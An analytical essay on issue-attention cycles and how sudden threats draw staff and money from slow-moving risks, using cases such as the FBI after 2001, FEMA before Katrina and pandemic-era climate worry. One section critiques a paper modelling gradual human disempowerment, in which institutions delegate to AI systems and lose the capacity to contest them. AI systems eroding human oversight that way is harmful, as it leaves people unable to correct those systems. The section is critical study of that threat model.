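# How surges of attention affect slow-moving risks in AI safety and security

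## Issue-attention cycles and slow-moving risks

Public attention to problems rises and falls, and money and staff often follow it. When a war, an epidemic or a new technology dominates the news, legislatures and company boards spend much of their time on it and less on other problems. Do problems that build slowly or take years to fix lose out while a faster threat dominates, and if so, is that a mistake? Political scientists have studied these cycles since the early 1970s, mostly through environmental policy and public health. The worry that slow problems lose out now also comes up in computer security and among people who work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI.

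### Downs's cycle

The usual starting point is "Up and Down with Ecology", a 1972 essay by the American economist Anthony Downs. Thingfinder's *Issue-attention cycle* (2018), a blog post, reproduces the core of it. Downs argued that public interest in a domestic problem mostly follows a cycle of its own and only loosely follows the state of the problem. His main example was the environment. American concern about pollution had shot up in the few years before he wrote, much faster than the environment itself had changed. He called the pattern the issue-attention cycle and divided it into five stages:

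1. The pre-problem stage. A bad condition exists, and some experts or interest groups are already alarmed, but the public has not noticed. Downs thought conditions were usually far worse at this point than later, when people did take an interest. Pollution had done its damage for a long time before the late 1960s.
2. Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm. Often after some dramatic events, the public becomes frightened and also confident that society can fix the problem quickly, without changing much about itself. For the environment, Downs pointed to damage that anyone could see, such as dirty city air, piles of solid waste and oil spills.
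3. Realising the cost. People learn that a real solution needs a lot of money, and that part of the problem comes from arrangements that millions of them like. Cars cause smog, and Americans went on buying cars. Downs placed the environment here in 1972, already edging into the next stage.
4. Gradual decline. Some people get discouraged, some push the thought away and some get bored. By this time another issue is usually in its own second stage, and its novelty gives it the stronger pull.
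5. The post-problem stage. The issue passes into what Downs called "a twilight realm of lesser attention", with occasional revivals. The agencies and programmes that the surge produced mostly survive, so the problem still gets more effort than it did before its discovery.

Downs thought the environment would also reach the fifth stage, but not soon, according to the review of his theory in *A visibilidade de desastres ecológicos no século XXI* (Fortunato and Penteado, 2018).

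Downs thought only some problems went through the cycle, and that these tended to share three traits. They hurt a minority, usually under 15 percent of the population, much more than they hurt most people. The arrangements that caused them brought real benefits to a majority or to a powerful minority. And they were unexciting, or had become so, as when the urban riots of the 1960s left the television news. Poverty, racism and bad public transport had all three traits.

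Downs expected attention to pollution to fade slowly because pollution fitted the pattern less well. It was visible and threatened nearly everyone. The public could blame a few rich villains, an anti-pollution industry had a financial interest in the issue, and "improving the environment" was vague enough for many groups to say they were doing it. By the same reasoning, attention to an invisible problem with no villain should fade quickly, if the public notices the problem at all.

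### Slow harm and slow remedies

A slow-moving risk is one whose harm accumulates gradually or whose remedy takes years, so people have to act well before they can see any damage. A risk can have either property without the other.

Antimicrobial resistance develops gradually as bacteria and other microbes evolve defences against the drugs that kill them, and no single month looks much worse than the one before. *Missing the Slow Train* (Olson, 2016) uses it as an example of "Slow Problems", in which small changes add up over decades or longer. The paper cites the World Health Organization's warning that resistance threatens the achievements of modern medicine.

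With a slow remedy, the harm may arrive overnight, but the fix has a long lead time, meaning the time from the decision to the finished job. The main example here is the replacement of today's public-key encryption, which lets two parties who have never met exchange secrets. Each user publishes one key, which anyone can use to lock a message, and keeps a private key that unlocks it. The scheme is safe only as long as certain mathematical problems, such as finding the prime factors of a very large number, are too hard for computers. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer, which calculates with the quantum states of physical systems, could solve those problems quickly. Nobody has yet shown a quantum computer large and reliable enough to break the keys in everyday use. One that could would also break the digital signatures that prove who sent a message or issued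 a piece of software. Post-quantum cryptography (PQC) means encryption and signature methods that run on ordinary computers but rely on different problems, which nobody knows how to solve quickly on either kind of machine. Moving to PQC takes years because the old methods are built into browsers, bank systems, chips and equipment that owners seldom replace. The danger also starts before the quantum computer exists, because an adversary can record encrypted traffic today and read it once the machine arrives, a tactic known as "harvest now, decrypt later". A medical record that must stay private for thirty years is at risk now if such a machine is twenty years away.

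Both kinds of slow-moving risk tend to lack a focusing event. The political scientist Thomas Birkland gave the term its standard definition in the 1990s. A focusing event is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, affects a particular place or community, and becomes known to the public and officials at the same time. Earthquakes and oil spills qualify. Slow harm rarely does, because it is spread across many places and over time. A resistant infection kills one patient in one hospital, and the hospital may well record some other cause. Olson's example is influenza, which in some years kills more than 40,000 Americans without much alarm, while a few dozen deaths from a terrorist's bioweapon would dominate the news. He attributes this to brains that evolved to notice abrupt and intentional threats. That explanation is hard to test, but the point about visibility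 doesn't depend on it.

Slow remedies have a different difficulty, because the focusing event is often the disaster itself, and by then it is too late to prepare the remedy. For example, a mass measles vaccination campaign due in Bangladesh in 2024 did not take place, and vaccine ran short in 2024 and 2025. Ahmed (2026), in *Threat Amplified, Blame Restrained*, found only seven measles headlines from before 2026 in the archived pages of seven national English-language newspapers. Then an outbreak brought more than 97,000 suspected cases, and the number of headlines rose from 32 in March to 172 in May. The problem may be worse for harvest now, decrypt later, because the public sees little sign of interception, and anyone who can read an opponent's secrets has good reason to keep quiet about it.

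A focusing event also doesn't guarantee action. Guber and Bosso (2012) point out in *High Hopes and Bitter Disappointment* that the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of April 2010 did nothing to save the climate bill then before the US Congress.

Two groups now have to weigh fast-moving threats against slow ones. Security buyers, the executives and agencies that decide what an organisation spends on computer security, have to deal this year with attackers who use AI, and also with an encryption change that may take a decade. The AI safety field, made up of the researchers, funders, institutes and advocates who work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, can focus on the dangers of the newest models or on harms that may build up gradually, such as people losing control of institutions that come to depend on AI.

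### Three claims in one complaint

People who complain that a new threat is crowding out an old one are usually claiming that attention goes in cycles, that a surge of attention to one issue takes attention or money from another, and that this shift is a mistake. Each claim could be true or false on its own, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

The claim about cycles is the easiest to check because it requires only a long record of one issue. *Has the latest climate change issue-attention cycle peaked?* (Hulme, 2022) lists surges of Western media coverage of climate change in 1989–91, 2006–09, 2015–16 and 2019–21. So attention to a slow-moving problem can return several times, whereas Downs expected a long decline with only occasional revivals.

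Displacement is harder to show. It is a fall in attention, staff or money for one issue, against its earlier trend, because of a rise for another. Showing it requires records for both issues and some estimate of where the slower-moving one was heading anyway. Hulme's post illustrates the difficulty. In May 2022 Sky News moved its daily climate programme out of prime time, about a year after launching it. Hulme mentions the rising cost of living and the war in Ukraine as possible reasons. But the UN climate conference that the programme had been building up to was also over, climate protest movements were losing energy, and in his view a story about inevitable doom is hard to keep going. Coverage might have dropped even without competing issues.

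The fate of the American climate bill is similarly hard to explain. In March 2010, 28 percent of Gallup's respondents worried "a great deal" about global warming, down 13 points in three years, and by 2011 the bill had failed. Guber and Bosso blame the recession and the fight over health care reform, which looks like displacement, but also party conflict, well-funded opponents and possibly the coverage of leaked emails between climate scientists. No one can tell from one case how much each of these mattered.

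Downs combined cycles and displacement, since in his fourth stage people tire of an issue just as a newer one arrives. Rogers, Dearing and Chang (1991) defended something like this combination in *AIDS in the 1980s*. Scholars had treated stage models and competition models as rivals, but Rogers and colleagues held that each was half of the explanation: issues move through stages, or get stuck in them, because they compete for a limited number of places on the agenda. If they are right, a cycle is some reason to suspect displacement, but it doesn't show how large the displacement is.

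Even a proven displacement may not be a mistake. It is neglect only if spending on the slower risk falls below the level its expected marginal return justifies, and attention data alone cannot establish that. Downs noted that the federal anti-poverty office outlived the public's interest in poverty and that many of its programmes worked, though they had far less money than a decisive reduction in poverty would have required. Whether that lower spending was a mistake depends on what the money did elsewhere.

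### Measuring salience

Salience is how prominent an issue is in people's minds at a given moment, not how important it is. Researchers usually measure it in one of three ways, each with faults that matter when looking for displacement.

Counts of news stories are easy to collect and can cover many years, but they depend on how complete the archive is. Ahmed's monthly total fell from 172 headlines in May to 32 in June, partly because the Internet Archive had not yet captured some pages.

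Polls have asked about the "most important problem" facing the country since 1935. Most respondents name one or two problems, so when one rises, others tend to fall even if nobody has stopped caring about them. Resources' *Environment an enduring concern* describes this happening after the surge that Downs wrote about. Pollution largely dropped out of the answers to open questions about the biggest problems, so a researcher using only those answers would have reported a collapse in concern, but polls that asked about the environment directly found lasting support for protecting it.

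Search data, such as Google Trends (which covers the years since 2004), respond to events within hours. But they do not distinguish curiosity from concern, and Google's index measures a topic's share of all searches, so it too can fall when the number of people searching for the topic has not.

### Do the stages show up in the data?

An early test, *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985), covers 2,071 events between March 1933 and July 1982 in which the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation, sorted by policy area and decade. Almost every area had a clear peak. The environment had the sharpest, with 67 percent of its events in the 1970s, and natural resources had the flattest, with 29 percent in its peak decade. These peaks are weaker evidence than they seem, because some decade has to come out highest and a perfectly even spread over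 five decades would put 20 percent in each.

They also found that, in five areas they treated as peaking in the 1940s or 1960s, activity averaged 66 percent higher after the peak than before, as Downs had predicted. That figure is somewhat inflated because their last "decade" covers twelve and a half years, from 1970 to mid-1982. Transportation had 16 or 17 percent of its events in each decade before its peak and 19 percent in the longer period after, so its yearly rate did not rise. Welfare shows a clearer rise, with 8 to 13 percent of its events in each decade before its peak and 28 percent after.

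Peters and Hogwood also compared these records with 79 Gallup polls. In seven of twelve policy areas, organisational activity peaked in the same decade as public concern, and in four others it peaked in the following decade. This fits the idea that government follows attention with a lag, though they admit that decades are a coarse unit.

Later studies have found mixed evidence for the cycle. Fortunato and Penteado's review includes studies that found it in American newspaper coverage of climate change from 1980 to 1995 and in *New York Times* reporting on terrorism from 2001 to 2007. It also includes a study of twenty years of Canadian press coverage of drug funding, in which the second, third and fourth stages happened at once. Michael Howlett wrote in 2000 that empirical studies had found no evidence of the cycle, but Fortunato and Penteado think this goes too far.

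Whether a study finds Downs's issue-attention cycle depends heavily on what it counts as evidence. Ahmed reads the Bangladeshi coverage as a match for Downs, and the number of headlines does rise and fall. But Ahmed treats the growing death toll as the "recognition of cost", whereas Downs meant the cost of solving the problem, which was supposed to make people look away. The rise and fall in headlines would also fit coverage that simply followed the outbreak as it started and subsided. *Attention Cycles and Frames in the Plant Biotechnology Debate* (Nisbet and Huge, 2006) made the broader criticism that many studies had observed waves of attention but few had tested what drives them.

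Downs's own forecast has not held up well. More than four decades later, the environment was still in the news and on the political agenda, and Fortunato and Penteado attribute the failure to his never defining "issue". Attention to a single oil spill rises and falls roughly as he described, but "the environment" includes every spill, drought and climate summit, so some part of it is always in the news. Anyone who wants to know whether a slow-moving risk is losing attention faces the same choice of how broadly to define the issue. Coverage of "encryption" may hold steady for years while the post-quantum migration gets almost none.

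## How a sudden threat takes resources from a slow one

A burst of headlines takes resources from work on a slow-moving risk only if it changes how people use limited time or money. This usually happens in steps. After a focusing event, the new threat takes a place on a crowded agenda, managers move people to it, the budget follows, and the existing work loses some of the people who knew how to do it. At each step, some resources can grow quickly and others cannot, and how much existing work is displaced depends on the balance between them.

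### A place on the agenda

In *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (1988), the sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk argue that problems compete for notice in "public arenas", such as newspapers, television, legislatures, courts, campaign groups and foundations. Each arena has a carrying capacity, which limits how many problems it can deal with at once. A newspaper has only so many columns, a legislative committee only so many days for hearings, and a foundation only so many staff to read proposals. There are far more bad conditions than the arenas have room for, so the number of problems the public recognises at any time depends more on the arenas' capacity than on how many bad conditions exist.

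Hilgartner and Bosk thought that arenas favour drama and novelty, and that audiences tire of familiar problems. People who work in one arena also watch the others, so news coverage leads to legislative hearings, and hearings lead to more coverage. A focusing event is dramatic and new on the day it happens, and it can take places in many arenas within a week. People who work on a slow problem such as antimicrobial resistance have to make a familiar story sound new.

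Carrying capacity hardly changes over a few weeks, but it can grow considerably over a few years because a legislature can create a new committee and a newspaper can hire a specialist. When an agenda is full, the issue that loses its place may be another fast-moving story, or sport, rather than a slow-moving risk. Slow-moving risks rarely make the front page anyway, so they probably lose more in staff than in coverage. Hilgartner and Bosk extended the idea to individuals, who have limited time, money and compassion, but whether one worry drives out another in a person's mind is a question for experiments.

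### Staff hours and budget lines

The political scientists Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner argue that governments process information disproportionately. Officials can think seriously about only a few problems at a time, so they ignore gradual evidence for years and then react to it all at once.

In *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets*, Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues (2009) examined the size of budget changes in many Western democracies. They found that the changes followed a power function, in which each doubling in size makes a change rarer by about the same factor. If officials had adjusted spending a little in response to each of many small, unrelated pieces of news, the changes would have roughly followed a bell curve, with many moderate changes and almost no huge ones.

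If budget changes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 percent, changes of more than 40 percent are about 700 times rarer than changes of more than 20 percent. Under a power function with an exponent of 2, they are only four times rarer. So most budget lines change very little in most years, and a few change a lot.

Jones and colleagues found the pattern in presidential and parliamentary systems and at different levels of government. They attributed its general form to how people and organisations handle information, and the differences between countries to their institutions. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective*, Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues (2009) compared several decades of government activity in the United States, Belgium and Denmark. In each country, friction was greater at later stages of the policy cycle. Friction means whatever holds a decision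 back until enough pressure has built up, such as the number of people who have to agree to it.

In the weeks after a focusing event, the legislature has already voted the year's budget and the number of trained staff is fixed, but a manager can reassign people in an afternoon. The slow threat therefore loses staff time first, and this loss may not show in the budget. Later, the budget can grow and the organisation can hire more people, though only as fast as it can train them.

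Neither study by itself shows that sudden threats take money from slow ones. A jump in one budget line may be funded by cuts to another, by taxes or by borrowing, and the distribution of changes does not show which. But the pattern is bad for slow remedies, because a ten-year programme needs an adequate budget every year, not one large increase followed by neglect.

### The FBI after September 2001

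The clearest case of staff moving ahead of the budget comes from the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI). In May 2002, eight months after the September 11 attacks, the bureau made counterterrorism and counterintelligence its top priorities, and its director transferred more than 500 agents out of criminal work. Two audits examined what happened to the work those agents left: *FBI Transformation* (2004), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, and *The External Effects of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Reprioritization Efforts* (2005), by the Justice Department's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General.

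Financial crime is the part of this case relevant to slow-moving risks, because fraud tends to build up quietly over years and a complicated investigation can also take years. The Inspector General compared fiscal years 2000 and 2004 (a US fiscal year ends on 30 September). "Traditional crime" in these figures includes drugs, violent crime, white-collar crime and civil rights cases. White-collar crime includes financial crime and the kinds of fraud in the last four rows.

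| Work | 2000 | 2004 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional crime: positions allocated | 6,896 | 5,753 | −17% |
| Traditional crime: agents actually working | 6,664 | 4,474 | −33% |
| White-collar crime: positions allocated | 2,460 | 2,342 | −5% |
| White-collar crime: agents actually working | 2,385 | 1,882 | −21% |
| Financial crime: agents working | 1,641 | 1,335 | −19% |
| Bank fraud under $100,000: agents working | 111 | 20 | −82% |
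| Bank fraud of $100,000 or more: agents working | 287 | 243 | −15% |
| Health care fraud: agents working | 418 | 377 | −10% |
| Corporate fraud: agents working | 159 | 258 | +62% |

The FBI moved many more agents off criminal work than it had planned to. In 2000 it used 232 fewer agents on traditional crime than it had allocated, and by 2004 the shortfall was 1,279. The number of agents working on traditional crime fell by 2,190 over that period, 1,143 through the formal transfer and 1,047 through the growth of this shortfall. FBI officials said field offices had orders to leave no terrorism matter unaddressed, so they borrowed agents whenever a new lead came in.

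Allocated positions for white-collar crime fell by 118, but the number of agents actually working on those cases fell by 503, mostly because agents were borrowed for other work. Most attempts to find displacement in published budgets probably miss losses like this, because budgets record what an organisation planned to do.

The FBI's work on health care fraud held up better than most of the work around it, and had dedicated funding from an account that Congress created in 1996. This funding limited the borrowing of agents but did not stop it. In 2004 the account paid for 420 positions, but the FBI used only 377 agents on this work.

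The Inspector General's figures show that the FBI had 138 more field positions across terrorism and crime in 2004 than in 2000. Terrorism-related work gained 1,013 positions, so everything else lost a net 875, or 1,143 if a new cybercrime programme is excluded. Other work shrinks whenever spending on a fast-moving threat rises by more than the total budget, even if the budget is growing. GAO, using a larger count of positions, found that the FBI's field force grew by 7 percent between 2002 and 2004, yet the bureau kept borrowing agents from criminal work. Hiring can also lag behind funding. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) had money for several hundred new agents at the time, but it spread out the hiring so that offices, cars and training could keep up.

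#### Who filled the gap

The number of financial-crime cases fell faster than the number of agents working on them. The FBI opened 40 percent fewer cases in 2004 than in 2000 (10,463, down from 17,402), and the number it referred to federal prosecutors fell by 38 percent. One reason is that the bureau revised its dollar thresholds for taking cases in August 2002, and afterwards it mostly took large ones. The revision looks like a result of the bureau's change of priorities, because it came three months later and a threshold is an obvious way for a short-staffed office to ration its work, though it could count as a separate cause. One US Attorney told GAO that criminals seemed to know about the thresholds and were keeping counterfeit cheque fraud just below them.

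A loss to the FBI is a loss to the fight against fraud only if nobody else takes over the work, and here results differed sharply by type of crime:

- Violent crime. FBI referrals to prosecutors fell by 10 percent between 2001 and 2003, but the federal firearms agency's referrals rose from 6,919 to 10,789, and the total for all agencies rose by 29 percent.
- White-collar crime as a whole. Over the same two years FBI referrals fell by 1,610, and those of other agencies rose by 875, which made up a little over half the loss.
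- Health care fraud. Between 2000 and 2004 the health department's own inspectors added 77 referrals, against an FBI loss of 231.
- Bank fraud. FBI referrals fell by 1,700 between 2000 and 2004, and the total from all federal agencies fell by 1,701.

Other agencies seem to have filled in where they already had the staff and legal powers. They did not do so for most bank fraud. Local police told the Inspector General that they lacked the expertise for such cases and that many of them were never investigated.

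GAO looked at totals for all federal agencies and called the effect of the shift inconclusive, while the Inspector General looked at narrower categories and found gaps. Both can be right, because the answer depends on how broadly the researcher defines the issue, as it did with "the environment" and oil spills.

The Inspector General also surveyed 3,514 state and local agencies and received 1,265 responses. In white-collar crime, 9 percent reported harm from the FBI's shift, 61 percent no effect and 11 percent a benefit. This is evidence against a general collapse, but the survey is a poor test for bank fraud, which many small police departments rarely investigate. Local officials were more worried in the interviews, although the auditors chose some of the departments for their strongly positive or negative survey answers.

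#### Lost skills

Some of the damage may have lasted after the numbers recovered. Officials at six US Attorneys' offices commented on the remaining agents' experience, and some said that the FBI had moved experienced fraud investigators to counterterrorism squads and that the quality of its cases had suffered. One US Attorney said, "The white-collar crime expertise of the FBI is gone." FBI officials told GAO that the experienced agents who had left drug work were unlikely to come back.

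All of this is opinion, some of it from prosecutors who wanted more cases, and GAO said it could not fully assess the quality of investigations, but it is plausible. A manager can send back a hundred agents as quickly as he took them, but agents new to fraud will need years to become good at it. For a slow-moving risk, this may be the most harmful step, because the original emergency can be over before anyone notices the loss of expertise.

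#### Other explanations

Terrorism did not cause all of the decline. The FBI's work on telemarketing fraud was already shrinking, from 60 agents in fiscal 2000 to 52 in fiscal 2001, which ended less than three weeks after the attacks. In drug enforcement, Justice Department officials said they had chosen to pursue fewer and larger cases. The collapse of the energy company Enron in late 2001 also pulled agents into corporate fraud, so small bank frauds were competing for agents with both corporate fraud and terrorism. The number of agents on financial crime fell by 19 percent overall and by 27 percent excluding corporate fraud, though some of the rise in corporate fraud work may reflect a change in how the bureau classified cases.

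Still, the evidence of displacement is much stronger here than in studies of news coverage. The bureau gave written orders to move agents, its officials explained why they borrowed more, and records show where the agents came from. The evidence of harm to the public is weaker because the auditors counted agents and cases but had no count of undetected frauds.

### Mortgage fraud and the 2008 crisis

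Mortgage fraud was a slow-moving threat that the FBI identified before it became a disaster. In September 2004 Chris Swecker, who ran the bureau's criminal investigations, warned reporters that it had "the potential to be an epidemic". According to the Los Angeles Times' *FBI saw threat of loan crisis*, he and other investigators asked for more help but ended up with fewer people, and about 100 agents worked on mortgage fraud in 2007. John Pistole, the FBI's deputy director, told the US Senate in 2009 that the number was 120 in fiscal 2007 and 180 the following year (*Statement of John Pistole*). By comparison, after hundreds of American savings banks collapsed in the 1980s, the government put about 1,000 agents and forensic experts on the cases.

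Attorney General Eric Holder later accepted part of the criticism. According to Claims Journal's *Commission Presses U.S. AG Holder on FBI’s Mortgage Fraud Focus* (2010), he told the commission on the financial crisis that moving agents to counterterrorism may have made risky banking practices harder to pursue.

Because it moved agents to counterterrorism, the FBI probably missed a chance to act earlier on a threat it had recognised, but nobody can say how much smaller the financial crisis would otherwise have been. Pistole told the Senate that fraud was not the only source of the crisis. Federal bank regulators had boasted of their hands-off approach, and their failure may well have mattered more than the FBI's. The head of the FBI's financial crimes section told the Los Angeles Times that lenders did not want to listen while they were making money. A former federal prosecutor said that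 few victims or whistle-blowers come forward with evidence until losses are catastrophic. If so, extra agents in 2005 would have found it difficult to build cases. The administration had also moved effort to illegal immigration and child pornography, so terrorism was not the only competing priority.

The FBI was slow to reverse the shift. In February 2009, more than seven years after the September 11 attacks, JURIST's *FBI shifting focus from counterterrorism to combating fraud* (2009) reported that the bureau was considering moving some agents back from national security to financial fraud. By then the FBI had also taken people from other white-collar and criminal programmes to work on mortgage fraud, so the new emergency was displacing other work too.

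### Emergency preparedness before Hurricane Katrina

The 2001 attacks also changed how the United States prepared for disasters. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had long worked on an "all-hazards" principle, with the same plans and teams for a flood, an earthquake or an attack. In March 2003 it lost its independence and joined the new Department of Homeland Security, whose first purpose was to prevent terrorism. Much of the responsibility for preparedness grants went to a separate office that specialised in terrorism. GAO found that almost three of every four dollars that Congress gave the department for first responders in fiscal 2005 went to three programmes with an explicit focus on terrorism. (First responders are firefighters, ambulance crews, police and others who arrive first.)

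In July 2004, emergency planners rehearsed their response to a strong hurricane striking New Orleans, in an exercise called Hurricane Pam. They had not finished the follow-up plans when Hurricane Katrina struck on 29 August 2005, flooding most of the city and killing more than a thousand people. Many critics blamed the government's poor response on its shift in focus to terrorism.

The evidence that terrorism took money from hurricane preparedness is weaker than the evidence from the FBI. Congress had greatly increased grants for first responders after 2001, so terrorism's large share of the grants doesn't mean that hurricane preparedness got less money than before. GAO also found that most of the capabilities the department wanted local agencies to have would be useful in natural disasters as well as attacks.

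By the time of Hurricane Katrina, the Department of Homeland Security's organisation and grant programmes had shifted their focus to terrorism, but how much this added to the death toll remains uncertain. Other causes were serious too. Much of the flooding came from floodwalls with design faults that dated from well before 2001. City and state officials were late to evacuate people without cars, and several of FEMA's leaders had little experience of disasters. FEMA had also received similar criticism after Hurricane Andrew in 1992, when terrorism was not a priority.

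### Sahoo's model of policy myopia

The cases so far describe losses that were at least partly reversible. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that a similar process could become permanent. The paper imagines a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Policy myopia is the habit of putting visible crises ahead of structural risks that few people see. Gradual disempowerment means that people lose influence over their institutions little by little, without any sudden takeover. In Sahoo's view policy myopia is the main way in which gradual disempowerment would happen, through three mechanisms:

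- Salience capture. AI systems select and rank information to hold people's attention, so short, emotional crises look more urgent than large structural problems. Institutions start to follow attention even when they know that prevention would do more good.
- Capacity cascade. Each crisis uses up emergency funds, investigators and analysts. People who forecast long-term risks leave, because crises keep interrupting their work. Below a certain level, rebuilding costs more than institutions will pay.
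- Value lock-in. The AI systems keep pursuing the goals that people gave them at one moment, say 2026, while human values go on changing. By the time people object, their institutions no longer have the expertise to challenge the systems.

Each mechanism is supposed to strengthen the others, because institutions with less capacity hand more decisions to AI, which gives salience more influence and reduces capacity further.

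Sahoo puts part of this into two equations. Let C be human capacity, the ability of institutions to contest and change what AI systems recommend. Let D be delegation, the share of decisions about resources that institutions make without human deliberation, from 0 to 1. Let U be 1 in a year when capacity goes unused and 0 otherwise. Then:

C next year = C this year × (1 − δ × D − α × U)

Here δ is the yearly loss from full delegation, which Sahoo sets at 8 percent, and α is the yearly loss from disuse, set at 9 percent. In the other equation, delegation D rises when S, the strength of salience, rises or when capacity C falls, but the equation gives only these directions, not an exact form.

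With full delegation and no use of human judgement, capacity shrinks by 17 percent a year, to about 4 percent of its starting level after 18 years. In Sahoo's simulation, capacity falls below the point of no return after about 18 years. This takes about 25 years if people get formal registers for challenging AI decisions and minimum budgets weighted by impact. Budgets protected from crises extend it to about 38 years. A full package, which adds compulsory human deliberation, forums for debating values and barriers between economic, political and cultural systems, keeps capacity above the point of no return for longer and lets it recover.

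A simulation can reveal consequences of its assumptions that its author did not expect, but it is not evidence that institutions behave as assumed. Here the main result is close to being an assumption. Both terms inside the brackets are subtracted and nothing is added, so capacity can stay level or fall but never rise. This equation therefore cannot produce the recovery that Sahoo reports for the full package.

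Sahoo tested the result by varying δ and α, and found that the threshold always arrived, after 8 to 50 years. The paper treats this as a sign of robustness, but changing the speed of a decline cannot show whether capacity will decline. A fairer test would add a recovery term for hiring and training. If recovery could exceed 17 percent a year, capacity would not decline even in the worst case, and with slower recovery the outcome would depend on how much institutions delegated. The FBI's record suggests that the model needs such a term, since the bureau gave the Inspector General evidence that its work on health care fraud and public corruption had grown again in 2005.

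The values of δ and α are also shaky. Sahoo takes them from research on how organisations and people lose skills, but some of the references look out of place. The paper cites "No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory" for a monthly loss of 10 to 20 percent in complex cognitive skills, and an article on superintelligence and corporate capitalism for losses when staff change roles.

Sahoo offers a study of the US federal budget as real-world support. According to the study, inflation-adjusted spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, and from 86 to 52 percent of all federal spending. The percentages cannot be right as described, because the federal government spent more than $2.7 trillion in 2007. They fit as shares of prevention and crisis spending combined, which came to about $175 billion in both years. Even then, the result depends on which programmes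 count as prevention, and a fall over 17 years could have other causes, such as the spending caps Congress passed in 2011.

Sahoo acknowledges that the budget study covers a single country and that the model is deterministic, has uncertain parameters and treats salience as an outside force, although real actors can stir up outrage on purpose. The capacity cascade is the most plausible of the three mechanisms because something like its early stage happened at the FBI, where emergencies took more staff than planned and prosecutors saw expertise disappear. The FBI case provides no evidence that the loss becomes irreversible, however. Sahoo's equations do not test value lock-in because they contain no variable for values.

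### When a surge enlarges the budget

A surge can also help slow-moving work that looks related to it, because a frightening event can persuade a legislature or a board to spend more in total. Hilgartner and Bosk's arenas help explain this, since attention to one problem opens hearings, news columns and grant programmes to related problems and gives an audience to people who have worked on them for years.

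Several parts of the post-2001 record fit this. New federal money for first responders bought equipment and training that a town could also use in a flood. In the Inspector General's survey, more local agencies reported benefit than harm from the FBI's change of priorities in every broad category of crime, although most reported neither. Enron's collapse, which also drew a surge of attention, led the FBI to put more agents on corporate fraud while other fraud work was losing people.

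Enron also shows that a surge of attention can bring resources to only a narrow set of problems. The FBI assigned its extra agents to the kind of fraud that had been in the news and cut its work on small bank frauds by more than four-fifths. A scare about computer attacks may likewise raise money for replacing old encryption, but only if buyers see the two as one problem. Otherwise, they will spend the money on whatever would have stopped the latest attack.

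In the first months, a surge mostly moves existing people, because the budget and the trained workforce are nearly fixed. Extra money arrives a year or two later, and newly trained staff later still. A slow-moving programme may therefore lose people early in a surge and gain money towards its end, so a study of only one of these periods will find only the loss or only the gain.

More money doesn't guarantee higher priority, either. After the financial crisis drew attention to mortgage fraud, Congress gave the FBI $196 million to investigate it in fiscal years 2009 to 2011. But DS News reported that a 2014 audit found the bureau's criminal division had ranked mortgage fraud as the lowest threat in its lowest category of crime.

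## Does worry about one risk reduce worry about another?

Newspapers and legislatures can handle only so many problems at once, and people may also be limited in how much they can worry about. Psychologists use the term "finite pool of worry" for the idea that a new fear makes a person care less about an older one. If this happens, displacement could begin with voters, donors and managers, before any committee changes its agenda. Psychologists had an unusually good chance to test the idea during the COVID-19 pandemic, and a similar idea underlies a long argument among people who worry about different harms from AI.

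### The finite pool of worry

In 1991 the psychologists Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer proposed that people have a limited but renewable supply of emotional resources for coping with events, which would explain why people often prefer to receive two pieces of bad news on different days. Elke Weber applied this idea to risk in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (2006), arguing that when worry about one risk goes up, concern about others goes down, "as if people had only so much capacity for worry". She warned climate campaigners that frightening people about warming might reduce their concern about other risks.

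Weber's main evidence came from an experiment in which farmers in Argentina made the same planting decisions in two scenarios. In each, they rated from 0 to 10 how much they worried about politics, the climate, the cost of their supplies and the price of their crops. The second scenario added a seasonal forecast of bad weather. Worry about climate rose and worry about politics fell, although the political situation had not changed. Within each scenario, farmers who worried more about politics tended to worry less about climate, with correlations of −0.50 and −0.47. The apparent trade-off may come from rating the four worries together, since a farmer who has just raised one score may lower another to mark the difference, without feeling any calmer about that risk.

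Weber (2010), in *What Shapes Perceptions of Climate Change?*, attributed a fall in Americans' concern about climate change to the financial crisis. The share who told the Pew Research Center that climate change was a "very serious" problem fell from 47 percent in April 2008 to 35 percent in October 2009. As with the similar fall in Gallup's polls, we can't tell from the figures alone how much of the change was due to the crisis.

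Weber also called attention a scarce resource, one that people cannot save or borrow like money. Attention is easy to confuse with worry, but someone may not think about climate change for a month and still tell a pollster that it is very serious. A surge of news could therefore use up people's attention without changing their worries.

### Climate change during the pandemic

COVID-19 was a nearly ideal test because it gave almost everyone a new worry within a few weeks without making climate change any less dangerous.

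*Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 2,777 UK residents in April 2019, 1,858 of whom were surveyed again in June 2020, after three months of lockdown. Answers to three of the four questions about the seriousness of climate change did not change significantly. On the fourth, about the danger to "you and your family", the average answer fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. Belief that climate change is real and that people cause it rose very slightly. When asked which was the bigger threat to the future of the world, 55 percent chose climate change and 33 percent chose COVID-19.

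The fourteen-month gap included school climate strikes and the Australian wildfires, which might have raised worry by about as much as the pandemic lowered it. But Evensen and colleagues found no link between having heard of such events and a change in views, so this is probably not the explanation.

Attention to climate change did fall on Twitter. In about 124 million tweets sent from the UK, the share containing the word "climate" averaged 0.145 percent in the year before March 2020 and 0.064 percent in the months after. If the number of tweets containing the word had stayed the same, total tweeting would have had to more than double to produce this drop.

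Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), including Weber, set out in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* to measure attention and worry separately in the United States, Italy and China. Their poster on the project, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (2020), described about 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles, collected between December 2019 and August 2020. When COVID-19 cases rose, people paid less attention to climate change and terrorism but worried about both more. They paid more attention to unemployment and the economy, which the pandemic affected.

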